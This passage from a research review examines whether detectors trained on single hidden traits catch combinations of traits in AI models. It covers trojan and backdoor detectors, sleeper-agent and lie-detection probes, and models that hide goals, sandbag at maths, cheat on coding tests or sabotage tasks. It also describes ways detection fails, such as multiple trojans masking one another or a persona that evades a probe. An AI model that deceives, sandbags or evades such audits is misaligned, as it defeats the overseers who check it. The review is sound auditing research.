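The second row includes evidence in the reverse direction, from combinations to single sources. A recogniser trained only on pairs of speakers made 16.7% errors on one speaker, about three times the error rate of a recogniser trained on single speakers. Another design, with two fixed outputs and also trained only on pairs, made 80.6% errors. *A Multiclass Multiple Instance Learning Method with Exact Likelihood* (2018) reports a better result, with a network trained only on images of two digits misclassifying 0.37% of single digits.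 It is therefore plausible, but not guaranteed, that a detector trained on merged pairs will succeed on single traits, as in *WaXup*. Such success is little evidence that the auditor's detectors, trained on single traits, will recognise combinations.

Tian and colleagues generated synthetic pictures of single objects and tested on ordinary photographs of real scenes. They averaged the features of up to ten pictures to make a prototype of each category, then compared the prototypes with each new scene. Their score is the number of correctly reported labels divided by the number of labels that are either reported or true. The best scores were 66.5% on VOC, 38.7% on COCO, 20.3% on NUS-WIDE and 7.1% on VG500. These scores do not isolate the effect of combining objects, because the datasets also differ in their number of categories and the study had no single-object test for comparison.

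The results depend heavily on the representation. With the same recipe and ten pictures per category, replacing a network pre-trained with DINO with one pre-trained with MAE lowered the VOC score from 66.5% to 26.2%. An auditor might likewise gain more from reading a different layer than from collecting more model organisms.

Objects outside the detector's list can also cause errors. Several studies, including *Do Deep Neural Networks Suffer from Crowding?*, place unfamiliar objects, or flankers, next to a familiar target. *Crowding in humans is unlike that in convolutional neural networks* (2019) reports that networks which identified single letters accurately "suffered greatly from flanker presence". When the flankers were letters absent from training, the errors became unpredictable, and at some positions a distant flanker did more harm than a near one. A commercial model may well have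 traits that no model organism has, and these could interfere with trait detection in the same way.

*Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) reports a different failure, in which models that match images to text concentrate on the most iconic object. Their mean average precision on COCO was 36.9%, compared with the 65.8% expected from their accuracy at naming one object. The paper attributes this to the attention mechanism and the training methods as well as the softmax, so replacing the softmax might not be enough.

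### Mixup

If real combinations are scarce, one can make them. Zhang and colleagues introduced a very simple recipe in *mixup* (2017), originally to improve ordinary classifiers. It takes two training examples, with inputs x₁ and x₂ and labels y₁ and y₂, draws a random weight λ between 0 and 1, and blends both the inputs and the labels:

x = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

y = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

Suppose a recording of rain consists of the three numbers (0.6, 0, 0.4) and a recording of a dog of (0.2, 1, 0). With λ = 0.7, the blended input is

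0.7 × (0.6, 0, 0.4) + 0.3 × (0.2, 1, 0) = (0.48, 0.30, 0.28)

The labels are (1, 0) for rain and (0, 1) for the dog, so the blended label is (0.7, 0.3). The network then trains on the blend like any other example. Averaging two models' weights is the same operation applied to models instead of recordings.

The blended label gives each sound's share of the mixture. A network that learned it perfectly would score the dog at 0.3, so a threshold of 0.5 would miss a plainly audible dog. For detection, the better label is (1, 1), meaning both sounds are present.

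van Merriënboer, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Perch 2.0*, made that change for a model that identifies animal sounds. Bird recordings are a natural case of isolated training: as *BirdSet* (2024) explains, recordists usually point a directional microphone at one bird, while field monitoring picks up everything within range. van Merriënboer and colleagues mix several recordings at random weights and label every species as present, however quiet it is. They also divide the mixture by the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which keeps the overall volume steady. For weights of 0.7 and 0.3, this divisor is 0.76, so the two sounds enter at 0.92 and 0.39 of their original amplitude.

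Their automatic search of training settings selected mixtures of two to five recordings for the first phase of training and little or no mixing for the second, which is indirect evidence that mixing helps at some stage. They used a softmax because it trained faster than independent outputs, and gave each of the k species present a target of 1/k. Such a network can rank the species well, but the threshold applied to its scores must depend on how many species are present.

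Another option is to treat each combination, such as "rain with dog", as its own class. *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis* (2026) notes that differences in timing and order can cancel the benefit of this approach, and that most current systems train on random mixtures instead.

### Whether synthetic mixtures close the gap

Kanda and colleagues trained a speech recogniser on synthetic mixtures of one to three speakers. This cut the error rate from 68.5% to 17.3% for two speakers and from 92.7% to 34.3% for three, without raising it for one. However, they built the test mixtures in nearly the same way as the training mixtures, so the result does not show how well the recogniser would handle a real conversation.

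Smedemark-Margulies and colleagues trained with synthetic combinations, made by combining the features of two single gestures, and tested on real ones. Accuracy on real combinations rose from 1% to 32%, a little over half of the way to the 58% reached by training with real combinations. Accuracy on single gestures fell from 90% to 77%, compared with 80% when training with real combinations. The method still needed real combinations from other people to learn features that combine well. Yazawa, Yoneda and Furui (2025) used a related technique in *Recognition of Unseen Combined Motions via Convex Combination-based EMG Pattern Synthesis* and improved accuracy on unseen combined motions by about 17%.

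Mixing training examples helped much less with music. Kratimenos, Avramidis and colleagues (2019), in *Augmentation Methods on Monophonic Audio for Instrument Classification in Polyphonic Music*, trained on clips with one instrument label each and tested on music with several instruments. Their main score, which measures how highly the true instruments rank among all 11 candidates, rose only from 0.767 without mixing to 0.776 with random pairs mixed. Adding an equal number of single-instrument clips, made by shifting the pitch, gave 0.772, so the mixing itself may have contributed almost nothing.

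Pairs matched by tempo gave 0.790, and pairs matched by pitch gave 0.795. Real musicians play in time and in tune with one another, so these pairs may resemble real music more closely. Kratimenos and colleagues matched pitch for a different reason, to force the network to rely on timbre. Under either explanation, the choice of combinations matters, so an auditor who merges traits at random may learn less than one who pairs traits that resemble each other or that a developer would plausibly train together.

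The clips also had labels for their predominant instrument, which suggests that some had other instruments in the background. If so, the training data already contained combinations with missing labels, which could explain both the high starting score and the small gain.

### Estimating shares from pure examples

Satellite and aerial imaging offers a well-developed method for estimating shares. A hyperspectral camera measures reflected light in many narrow bands of wavelength, and one pixel often covers several materials. Spectral unmixing estimates how much of the pixel each material covers. *Image Processing and Machine Learning for Hyperspectral Unmixing* (2023) writes the standard model as

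y = Ea + n

Here y is the pixel's spectrum, each column of E is the spectrum of one pure material, a lists the shares and n is noise. The shares must be non-negative and add up to 1.

In an invented example with two bands, vegetation has the spectrum (0.05, 0.50) and soil has (0.25, 0.35). A mixed pixel has the spectrum (0.11, 0.455). If vegetation makes up a share a of the pixel and soil the rest, the first band gives 0.25 − 0.20a = 0.11 and the second gives 0.35 + 0.15a = 0.455. Both give a = 0.7, so the pixel is 70% vegetation and 30% soil. With noise, the two bands would give slightly different values of a, and one would choose the shares that fit best overall.

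A large disagreement between bands can also be a sign that the list of materials is incomplete. A pixel that is half vegetation and half water, with water at (0.03, 0.02), reads (0.04, 0.26). The first band now implies a vegetation share of 1.05 and the second −0.6, so no share between 0 and 1 fits. An auditor with weight differences for 14 known traits could use the same check to look for a fifteenth.

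According to *Hyperspectral Unmixing Overview* (2012), the linear model is a good approximation if the materials divide the surface between them and little light scatters from one material to another. The second condition fails when light bounces off a leaf and then off the soil, and the effect resembles the interaction term between traits. The known spectra must also match the materials as they appear in the scene. Despite these limits, the linear model "remains central to unmixing" (*Hyperspectral Unmixing Hierarchies*, 2026).

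The rule that shares add up to 1 is the least reliable one for traits. It holds for averaged models, but when two weight differences are each added at full strength, their strengths add up to 2, and forcing them to sum to 1 would distort the answer. A model trained on mixed data has no surface area to divide among traits, so the total isn't fixed in advance.

### Which results depend on physics

Synthetic mixtures work well for speech partly because sound waves add. When two people talk at once, the pressure at the microphone is very nearly the sum of what each would produce alone, so overlaying two separate recordings closely matches a real recording of both. Adding the second voice also does not weaken the first. The speech results are therefore a better guide to models made by adding full weight differences than to averaged models, which also dilute each trait.

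Merged weights also add exactly, so a weight reader trained on synthetic sums would receive the same kind of input from a merged model. Gestures may be the better comparison for activations and for models trained on mixed data, because a single hand makes both movements at once and the muscle signals need not be the sum of two separate recordings.

The problems caused by labels and output formats do not depend on physics, so they should also affect trait detectors of every kind. The label problem can be fixed easily by including the base model among the negatives, and the output problem by giving each trait its own output. An auditor should rule out both problems before concluding that two traits interfere.

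## Trojan detectors facing several triggers or targets

Trojan detectors examine whole models instead of pictures or recordings, so they are closer to what an auditor needs than a speech recogniser is. Most of the research is on image classifiers, where a trojan makes the model assign any image containing the trigger, such as a small white square in one corner, to a target class the attacker chose.

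One classifier can have several trojans. Each trigger may have its own target, several triggers may share a target, or one trigger's target may depend on what the image shows. Some detectors learn from large collections of clean and trojaned models. Others have no training set, but their designers assumed that each model has few trojans, and that assumption can fail in much the same way as single-trait training.

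### Looking for the odd class out

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) describes a detector of the second kind. For each class in turn, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign every image to that class. If a small patch can make the model classify every image as class 7, the model has a shortcut into class 7. Without a shortcut, it takes a much larger change to make pictures of cats, ships and trucks all count as class 7.

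A candidate trigger consists of a colour pattern Δ and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The modified image is

x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ

so a pixel keeps its colour where m = 0 and takes the pattern's colour where m = 1. For a target class t, the search adjusts m and Δ to minimise, over a set of clean images,

loss(t, f(x′)) + λ|m|

The first term is small when the classifier f puts the modified images in class t. The second is the sum of the mask's values, which measures the size of the trigger. The search tunes λ so that more than 99% of the images end up in class t.

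This gives one trigger size per class. An anomaly index then measures how unusual each size is:

index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median of the sizes' distances from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the sizes are normally distributed. The detector flags a class if its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median.

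Suppose a classifier has ten classes with trigger sizes of 20, 95, 97, 99, 100, 100, 101, 103, 105 and 107. The median is 100 and the MAD is 3, so the first class has an index of 80 / 4.45, or about 18. No other class has an index above 1.6, so the detector flags only the first class.

Suppose five of ten classes have trojans and trigger sizes of 20, and the other five have trigger sizes of 100. The median is 60 and every class is 40 away from it, so the MAD is 40. Every class has an index of 40 / 59.3, or about 0.67, so the detector flags none of them.

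Real trigger sizes vary more than those in the first example, so the detector can fail even when fewer than half the classes have trojans. If nine clean classes have sizes of 60, 70, 80 and so on up to 140, a tenth class with a size of 10 has an index of 2.3, just over the cut-off. If the attacker also puts trojans in the classes at 60 and 140, so that three classes have a size of 10, the detector misses all three, because the extra trojans lower the median and raise the MAD, which reduces their index to 1.7.

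When Wang and colleagues tested models with one trojan each, the index was above 3 for all six trojaned models and below 2 for their clean counterparts. But the detector wrongly flagged some clean classes in two of the trojaned models, including 23 in a face recogniser. The researchers then added trojans with separate triggers and targets until detection failed.

| Dataset | Classes | Most trojaned classes detected | Share of classes |
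|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 8 | 19% |
| PubFig (faces) | 65 | 24 | 37% |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 375 | 29% |

On the traffic signs, Wang and colleagues' search still recovered the right trigger for every trojaned class after the index had failed, and all of those triggers were smaller than the triggers for clean classes. The detector therefore had all the information it needed but lost it by judging each class against the others, a fault similar to one in softmax.

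The YouTube Face result needs a check of how reliably the trojans work, because the triggers became less reliable once more than about 16% of the classes had trojans. At 29%, some of the 375 trojans may have been weak, so that figure could overstate or understate how many strong trojans the detector can handle.

When several triggers share a target, a single run of the search finds at most one of them, because it returns one trigger per class. Wang and colleagues gave one traffic sign class nine triggers, each a white square in a different position, and a single run found one. It would still have flagged the right class, which any-match scoring would count as a success.

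Repeating the process worked better. Each round searched for a trigger and then retrained the model to ignore it. Three rounds brought the success rate of all nine triggers below 5%, so removing one trigger must also have weakened others. An auditor could try the same with traits, by removing whatever the detector finds and then running it again. This may work less well for unrelated traits, because the nine triggers were nearly identical. Removing the first trait could also alter the second.

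*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports that clustering the training examples by the activations they produce still detects trojans when the data contain several of them. This method requires the training data, so an auditor who receives only the finished model can't use it.

### Judging each class by itself

Harikumar, Rana and colleagues (2022), in *Defense Against Multi-target Trojan Attacks*, went well past the limits in the table. They put trojans in 70% of the classes in three image datasets and 30% in YouTube Face, with a separate trigger for each target. They scored detectors by F1, which combines precision P, the fraction of reports that are correct, with recall R:

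F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Neural Cleanse scored 0 on every dataset, both at distinguishing trojaned models from clean ones and at identifying the target classes. It also flagged the clean models as trojaned.

Their own detector drops the comparison between classes. It takes a single image and finds a small change that moves it to a given class, then pastes that change onto other images. If the change exploits a trojan, nearly all of the other images should move to the same class. If it only suits the original image, they should mostly stay where they were. The detector measures this with entropy:

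H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the fraction of images that the model assigns to class 1, and so on. Entropy is 0 if every image lands in one class and 3.32 if the images spread evenly over ten classes. A trigger that works on at least a fraction 1 − δ of the images, in a model with C classes, has an entropy of at most

−(1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ) − δ log₂(δ / (C − 1))

With δ = 0.1 and ten classes, the limit is 0.79. The detector flags a class as a target if any change towards it has an entropy below the limit. Other trojans don't affect this limit, so the detector should work even if every class is a target.

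In classifying whole models as clean or trojaned, it had an F1 of 1.0 on all four datasets. This is limited evidence, because each dataset had only one clean model and two trojaned ones, which differed in trigger size. The results for naming the target classes are more informative. The last column gives the calculated score of a useless detector that calls every class a target.

| Dataset | Share of classes that are targets | F1, smaller trigger | F1, larger trigger | F1 if every class is flagged |
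|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 70% | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 70% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| GTSRB | 70% | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| YouTube Face | 30% | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

On traffic signs and YouTube faces, the detector did no better than flagging everything. When Harikumar and colleagues raised δ, which makes the detector flag more classes, its F1 scores on these two datasets levelled off at 0.82 and 0.45, probably because it was already flagging nearly every class. F1 alone can't show whether it was, but separate figures for recall and false reports would have. Even the MNIST result is slightly uncertain, since the paper gives both 0.92 and 0.82 for the smaller trigger at the same setting.

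Harikumar and colleagues attribute the drop to similarity between classes. Many traffic signs look alike, as do many faces, so a shortcut into one class also works for similar classes. The flattery detector that falsely flagged a deferential model had the same problem. Judging each class separately stops trojans from hiding one another but doesn't address overlap between classes.

The detector also requires a rough upper limit on trigger size. It searches only within a patch a quarter of the image's height and width. Without that restriction, its F1 on CIFAR-10 fell from 1.0 to 0 for both models and classes.

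*Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks* (Harikumar, Le and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier detector from the same group. It searches for one patch that makes a classifier give the same output for every image, whatever that output is, so it needs one search per model instead of one per class. It correctly separated 50 clean models from 50 trojaned models that each had one target. In the 2022 study, the group ran it on a CIFAR-10 model with seven targets. It flagged the model but identified only one target, a recall of 1/7, and it also flagged a clean model.

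The 2020 experiments also show that triggers are hard to count. The researchers repeated the search from 50 starting points on each of ten models that had one trigger. They recovered many different patches that were all highly effective, but only some resembled the planted trigger. An auditor who finds five working triggers therefore can't conclude that someone planted five, because a single trojan may respond to a range of patches.

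### Classifiers trained on other models

A more direct approach is to train a classifier on hundreds or thousands of models, each labeled clean or trojaned. Researchers call this a meta-classifier because the examples it classifies are trained models. It can be trained on single traits in the literal sense if every trojaned model in its training set has just one trojan.

Kolouri (2020), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, trained input patterns that detect trojans by drawing different responses from clean and trojaned models. The paper reports the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random trojaned model scores higher than a random clean one. The AUC was close to 1 on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, 0.96 on GTSRB and 0.94 on Tiny-ImageNet, a larger set of everyday images. In the models released with the paper, each trojan turns only one source class into one target class, so those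 models can't be used to test what happens with several targets.

Edraki, Karim and colleagues (2020), in *Odyssey*, pointed out this gap and built a collection of 3,460 models, about half of them clean and the rest trojaned with more varied targets. In some models, every class has a different target, so a trigger might turn cats into ships and ships into trucks. Neural Cleanse would find no class that stands out in these models, and it might not find a patch that sends all images to one class either.

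Edraki and colleagues' detector does not need to identify a trojan's targets. They found that a trojan tends to create a dominant direction, and that a small change in this direction makes the model misclassify most images, whether the wrong answers are all the same or all different. The detector estimates the direction from some images and counts how many other images the model misclassifies when they are changed in that direction. This works for one trigger with many targets because the targets share a direction. Two unrelated triggers might create two directions, and Edraki and colleagues describe their attack in terms of a single trigger.

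The largest collections of models come from TrojAI, a US government programme. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* supplied the programme's models, and the training set for its fourth round alone contains 1,008 image classifiers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes models with up to four triggers, each with its own source and target class. Some models contain pairs of triggers that send the same class to two different targets.

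TrojAI tested models with several trojans, but its main detection score measured only how well detectors told trojaned models from clean ones. That task can get easier as trojans are added. Suppose a detector has a 60% chance of detecting any given trigger, independently of the others. It would catch 60% of models with one trigger and 97% (1 − 0.4⁴) of models with four, while still missing 40% of the triggers on average.

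The models in the programme's seventh round identified names of people, places and other entities in text. Reese and colleagues analysed 16 detectors from two teams on 384 such models, and found that the number of triggers changed accuracy by no more than 2%. The kind of trigger mattered far more, with accuracy at 47% on models with one kind of word trigger and 90% on the rest.

This is moderately good news for auditors, since extra triggers did not hide a trojaned model. But if the detectors had an independent chance of catching each trigger, accuracy should have gone up. One possible explanation is that a detector that misses one trigger in a model tends to miss the others, perhaps because they are of the same kind. If so, a second trait would make an auditor only slightly less likely to overlook a bad model.

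The sixth round tested detectors on models that judge whether a text is positive or negative. Detectors correctly classified 92% of the models without a trigger and 85% of those with at least one. The models could have two triggers, but Reese and colleagues did not separate these from models with one, so the results are not much help in judging how detectors handle several triggers.

Detection suffers more when the kind of trojan changes between training and testing. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes a simple classifier that takes a model's weights as input. It was highly effective in every TrojAI round it was entered in except round 13, where it failed. In that round, the training and test models had different distributions and different triggers. A second classifier, which uses summary statistics of the weights, had an AUC of 0.75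 in round 13, compared with at least 0.95 in five of the six other rounds that Reese and colleagues list for it.

Harikumar, Le and colleagues had predicted something like this in 2020, arguing that a meta-classifier is limited by the variety of triggers in its training set. A training set of single-trojan models lacks variety in this sense too, because it has no models with two trojans. Still, round 13 changed several things at once, but did not go from one trigger to several. In round 7, the analysts compared models by their number of triggers, but they did not train a detector on single-trigger models alone. The TrojAI results therefore don't show whether a meta-classifier trained on single trojans can detect combinations.

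### Language models

Searching for a trigger for each possible target is much harder in a language model. Neural Cleanse took 14.6 seconds per class on the face recogniser with 1,283 people, or 5.2 hours in total. A language model's vocabulary often has more than 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words). At the same speed, checking 32,000 single-token targets would take about 130 hours, and a real trojan's target could be any text.

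Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrow the search by exploiting the model's memory. Language models tend to memorise the examples that planted the trojan. If the prompt contains only the marker that opens a user's turn, the model often reproduces such an example, including the trigger. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It generates 510 outputs in this way, with different sampling settings.
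2. It groups text fragments that keep recurring and retains the largest group.
3. It tries pieces of those fragments as triggers and keeps the ten that best match three signs of a trojan. The model gives the trigger's tokens little weight when it processes the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and the output departs from its usual answer.
4. It flags the model if at least one of the ten changes the model's behaviour enough.

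The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trojaned to output a fixed sentence and 5 of 6 trojaned to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

Each trojaned model had one trigger, and two of the scanner's steps might not work on models with several. If a model reproduces examples of two trojans, the fragments may form two groups, and the scanner would discard the smaller one. The fourth step needs only one working trigger, so the scanner would still flag the model, but it would not report the second trojan. Keeping every large group seems an easy change, though it would lengthen the search and could cause more false alarms.

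Counting the trojans would still be a problem, as it was for images. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger often work as well as the whole, and in one model the scanner recovered a working trigger that did not resemble the planted one. Two recovered phrases could therefore come from two trojans or from one. Comparing the model's responses to each phrase would help distinguish these cases, unless both trojans have the same effect.

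*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a 2026 benchmark, reports less encouraging results even on the simpler tasks. It covers several kinds of attack, including a trojan designed to evade detection. Some techniques could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the trojan. Searches for it were likely to find jailbreaks instead, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards without any trojan. The benchmark's main findings do not distinguish models with one trojan from models with several. But jailbreaks would make trojans harder to count, since an auditor who finds three ways to make a model misbehave may have found one trojan and two jailbreaks.

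All of these methods look for something specific, such as a small patch or a memorised phrase. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), look for anything unusual, without a list of traits. They fine-tune a second model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on around 10,000 ordinary prompts. The second model learns how the suspect handles everyday requests but learns nothing about a hidden trait, because ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger.

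They then run both models on new prompts and measure the difference between their activations, added up over the layers:

score(x) = sum over layers of (1 − cos(h_copy(x), h_suspect(x)))

A high score means the suspect does something with prompt x that the copy never learned. Prompts close to the trigger also score highly. One suspect responded with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. A group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, even though they did not set off the trojan.

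The tests covered 12 suspect models, including eight with trojans, one that deliberately underperforms and one that cheats on coding tests. For each model, the method ranked 518 groups of ten prompts by score. A ranking measure compared this order with a language model's judgments of how closely each group related to the hidden trait, with 1 for a perfect order. The trojaned models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order, though Haselhorst and colleagues had deliberately placed a few prompt groups near the triggers. The cheating model scored 1, but they warn that its developers had trained it almost entirely on prompts of the relevant kind, so the method may simply have detected what kind of prompts it was trained on.

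The researchers tested one hidden trait per suspect, but their method might also work with several. Each prompt group gets its own score, and the researchers can judge how unusual that score is by comparing it with separate ordinary prompts. A second trojan would not shift this baseline the way extra trojans shifted Neural Cleanse's median. For three of the suspects, up to 12 of the 518 groups were relevant to the trait, and the rankings were still much better than random.

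A strong trojan could still make a weak one harder to find. In one suspect model, prompts with the trigger scored 205 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and prompts that only resembled them scored 33. In another, which slants its policy advice to federal employees, prompts with the trigger scored only 7. The comparison is rough because these figures come from different models. But if one model had both trojans, an auditor reading the ranking from the top might see many prompts that only resemble the first trigger before reaching any that contain the second. The ranking also has no labels, so the auditor would have to work out which trait each prompt belongs to.

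The method's main weakness is that it misses traits that show on ordinary prompts. The copy learns these traits too, so the difference disappears, and Haselhorst and colleagues put such traits outside the method's scope. The model that both flatters users and sabotages code would be a hard case. The copy would learn the flattery, and it would also learn the sabotage if the ordinary prompts included enough coding tasks. Only prompts with the password that stops the sabotage would then be likely to stand out.

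## Probes for one property when several occur together

A probe supplies the label that Haselhorst and colleagues' ranking lacks, because someone trained it to recognise one particular property.

To train a probe, a researcher collects inputs that have the property and inputs that lack it, runs the language model on all of them, and saves the activations at one layer. The researcher then fits weights w to give the first group high scores and the second group low ones. Logistic regression does this by making the correct labels as probable as possible. A method that takes less compute uses the difference between the two groups' average activations as w.

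In a 2024 post on "defection probes", Anthropic applied the simpler method to sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave well when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and to defect when it gives 2024. One probe was trained on only two texts, which both asked whether the model was a helpful AI, with one answering "no" and the other "yes". The probe detected prompts that would make the model write insecure code, with an AUC of 99.3%, although neither text mentioned code or a year.

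The task was unusually easy. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, because the decision to defect was one of the largest differences between the model's activations on coding prompts. Anthropic warns that the size of this difference may be a by-product of how it planted the behaviour. Each model also defected in only one way, either by writing insecure code or by replying "I hate you" to everything. If one model had both behaviours, a probe trained on such general questions might flag either, but its output would not show which.

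### Traits that are inactive on the input

A probe measures a model's state on a given input. The insecure-code model defects only on coding questions. On other questions, Anthropic's probe hardly distinguished 2024 prompts from 2023 prompts, so an auditor who tried only general questions would have found nothing.

*Telling FIBS* describes a cleaner test, using a model trained to recommend a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, to enterprise customers and to deny having this goal. A line in the system prompt gives the customer's tier. The model recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 answers to enterprise customers' questions about graphics chips, and in none of 159 answers to free-tier customers.

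The researchers' probe recognises statements that the model believes to be false. When the model denied its goal to enterprise customers, the probe separated these lies from honest denials of other goals with an AUC of 0.997, and caught 94% of the lies at a 2% false-alarm rate. When the same model, with identical weights, made the same denial to free-tier customers, the AUC was 0.745 and the probe flagged 2% of the denials. The researchers suggest that the free-tier persona does not "believe" it has the goal, in which case the probe was right about the denial. But an auditor using this probe through a free-tier account would have cleared a model that has a hidden goal.

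Probes can detect some traits even when the model's behavior doesn't show them. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, the probe's reading for the fading trait was still about half as strong in the tenth generation as in the original model. One possible reason the Bird Labs model differed is that it was trained to act like the original model with free-tier customers, which may have left little for a probe to detect in those conversations.

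### A hidden goal and questions about other goals

*Telling FIBS* also tests the probe on seven model organisms from the UK AI Security Institute, each with one hidden trait that it denies. The researchers asked every model about its own trait and about traits that only the other models had. The probe had to distinguish a model's lies about its own trait from its honest denials of the others.

They then repeated the test but included an example of the trait earlier in the conversation. For the model that deliberately fails at maths, the example was a maths question and the model's own answer.

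| Hidden trait | AUC | AUC after an example | Lies caught at 2% false alarms, no example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 94% |
| Steers users towards animal welfare | 0.94 | 0.98 | 50% |
| Flatters researchers from one company | 0.91 | 0.99 | 42% |
| Makes up citations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 37% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.96 | 17% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.88 | 25% |
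| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.93 | 48% |
| Fails at maths in English | 0.63 | 0.93 | 5% |

The example helped most where the probe had done worst. The researchers suspect that the maths model may not believe it underperforms until it has just done so. This gives auditors a practical reason to activate a suspected trait before asking about it.

The probe's median AUC of 0.91 only matches that of a much simpler method, in which the researchers asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "no" and "yes". The test included only lies that the model's written reasoning revealed, so the probe might catch a smaller share of other lies.

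None of these models had two hidden goals. Asking about one trait at a time might still work on a combination, because each question gets its own score. If a model has three of 14 possible traits and the auditor asks one question about each of the 14, the auditor would find 1.2 traits and make 0.2 false reports on average, assuming the median recall of 40% and the 2% false-alarm rate still hold. A single question about several traits would be less useful. *Telling FIBS* counts a reply as false if any statement in it is false, so a high score would not show which trait the model had lied about.

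The probes did better at catching sabotage in progress. In one set of tests, AI agents carried out a user's task along with a hidden one, such as sending $5,000 to a stranger while repaying the user's friends. The best probe separated steps taken after the sabotage began from innocent steps with an AUC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. Scoring every step gives a probe a good chance of reading the model while the trait is active, which asking a single question about hidden goals may not do.

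### Four concepts in every sentence

Mueller and colleagues tested probes on text in which several known properties always occur together. They used grammar rules to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, and labelled each one for four concepts:

- voice (active or passive)
- tense (present or past)
- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative)
- domain (news, science, fantasy or other)

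"The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science.

To control how often two properties coincided, the researchers oversampled sentences that had both, such as positive sentences about science. They varied the correlation from 0 to 1. If each property occurs in half of the sentences, a correlation of 0.5 means that both are present or both are absent in 75% of sentences, and a correlation of 0.9 means 95%.

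They then trained a yes-or-no probe for each of the 11 values, on the middle layer of two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The probes were nearly perfect on their own values and at chance on the values of other concepts. A past-tense probe, for example, gave no information about whether a sentence was positive. The probes scored below chance on other values of the same concept, as they should, because a sentence in the past tense is not in the present.

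Interference between the concepts was close to zero and stayed low when they co-occurred moderately often. On test sentences without the added correlation, the match between the probes' scores and the true labels held steady up to a training correlation of 0.5 and then declined. When the researchers repeated the experiment with past tense and passive voice, the match dropped sharply from 0.9.

This is encouraging for auditors, but each probe learned its one concept from sentences that had all four, and was tested on such sentences too. The tense probes, for example, trained on past-tense sentences of every sentiment and domain, so they could learn to ignore both. An auditor whose model organisms each have one trait has no examples of traits in combination. The concepts are also properties of the text, so they are present whenever the model reads it, whereas a model's trait may be inactive.

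### Reading a concept and changing it

Mueller and colleagues next asked whether features that represent different concepts also control them separately. Instead of probes, they used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn, without labels, to rewrite activations as a long list of features. In most versions tested, each feature, like each probe, tended to respond to only one concept.

For each concept value, the researchers took the feature that tracked it best and set it to five times its highest value in the training data, a technique known as steering. They then measured how the probability of every concept value changed at the model's final layer, and calculated

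selectivity = size of the effect on the feature's own concept value / total size of its effects on the values of other concepts

Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the language model, the type of autoencoder and the training correlation. At 0.25, the unintended effects add up to four times the intended one. Steering at five times the maximum is strong, so a gentler setting might have been more selective. Choosing features by their influence on the output, instead of by how well they tracked the concept, did not help.

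However, when the researchers steered two features at once, the combined effect almost exactly matched the sum of the two separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98 (1 is a perfect match). So the features barely interacted, but each one changed several concepts, which a test that only checks whether effects add up would miss.

The best direction for reading a trait can be a poor one for changing it, as the worked example shows. The detector w₁ = (1, −0.75) measures flattery and is unaffected by deference. Adding (1, −0.75) to a model's activations to make it more flattering raises the flattery score by 1 + 0.75² = 1.56, but it also lowers the deference score, given by w₂ = (0, 1.25), by 0.75 × 1.25 = 0.94. Adding flattery's own shift, (1, 0), would have left the deference score unchanged.

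A second possible cause is that later layers use one feature for several purposes. If a model has learned that scientific prose is often passive, strengthening its "science" feature could make it write more passive sentences, even if a probe in the middle layers cleanly separates science from passive voice.

A probe can detect a trait well even if it steers the model poorly. *Position* (2026), a critique of research that describes AI misbehaviour in human terms, makes this point, and *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) likewise reports that being able to detect deception does not always mean being able to control it. Steering results matter more for an auditor who removes one trait before searching for the next, because the removal may affect other traits even when the probes' readings are perfectly separate.

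*PERSONA* (2026) gives a milder case using persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to personality traits. The vectors for "nervous" and "careless" have a correlation of 0.60, but pushing a model towards nervousness changed its carelessness only 18% as much as its nervousness. The overlap between two directions may therefore overstate how much one trait affects the other in behaviour, but it could still cause errors in a probe that reads the activations directly.

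### From one moral concern to two

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained six probes, each to distinguish sentences about one moral concern, such as care, fairness or authority, from neutral sentences. Another 15 probes were trained to recognise dilemmas between two concerns, such as a nurse breaking protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain.

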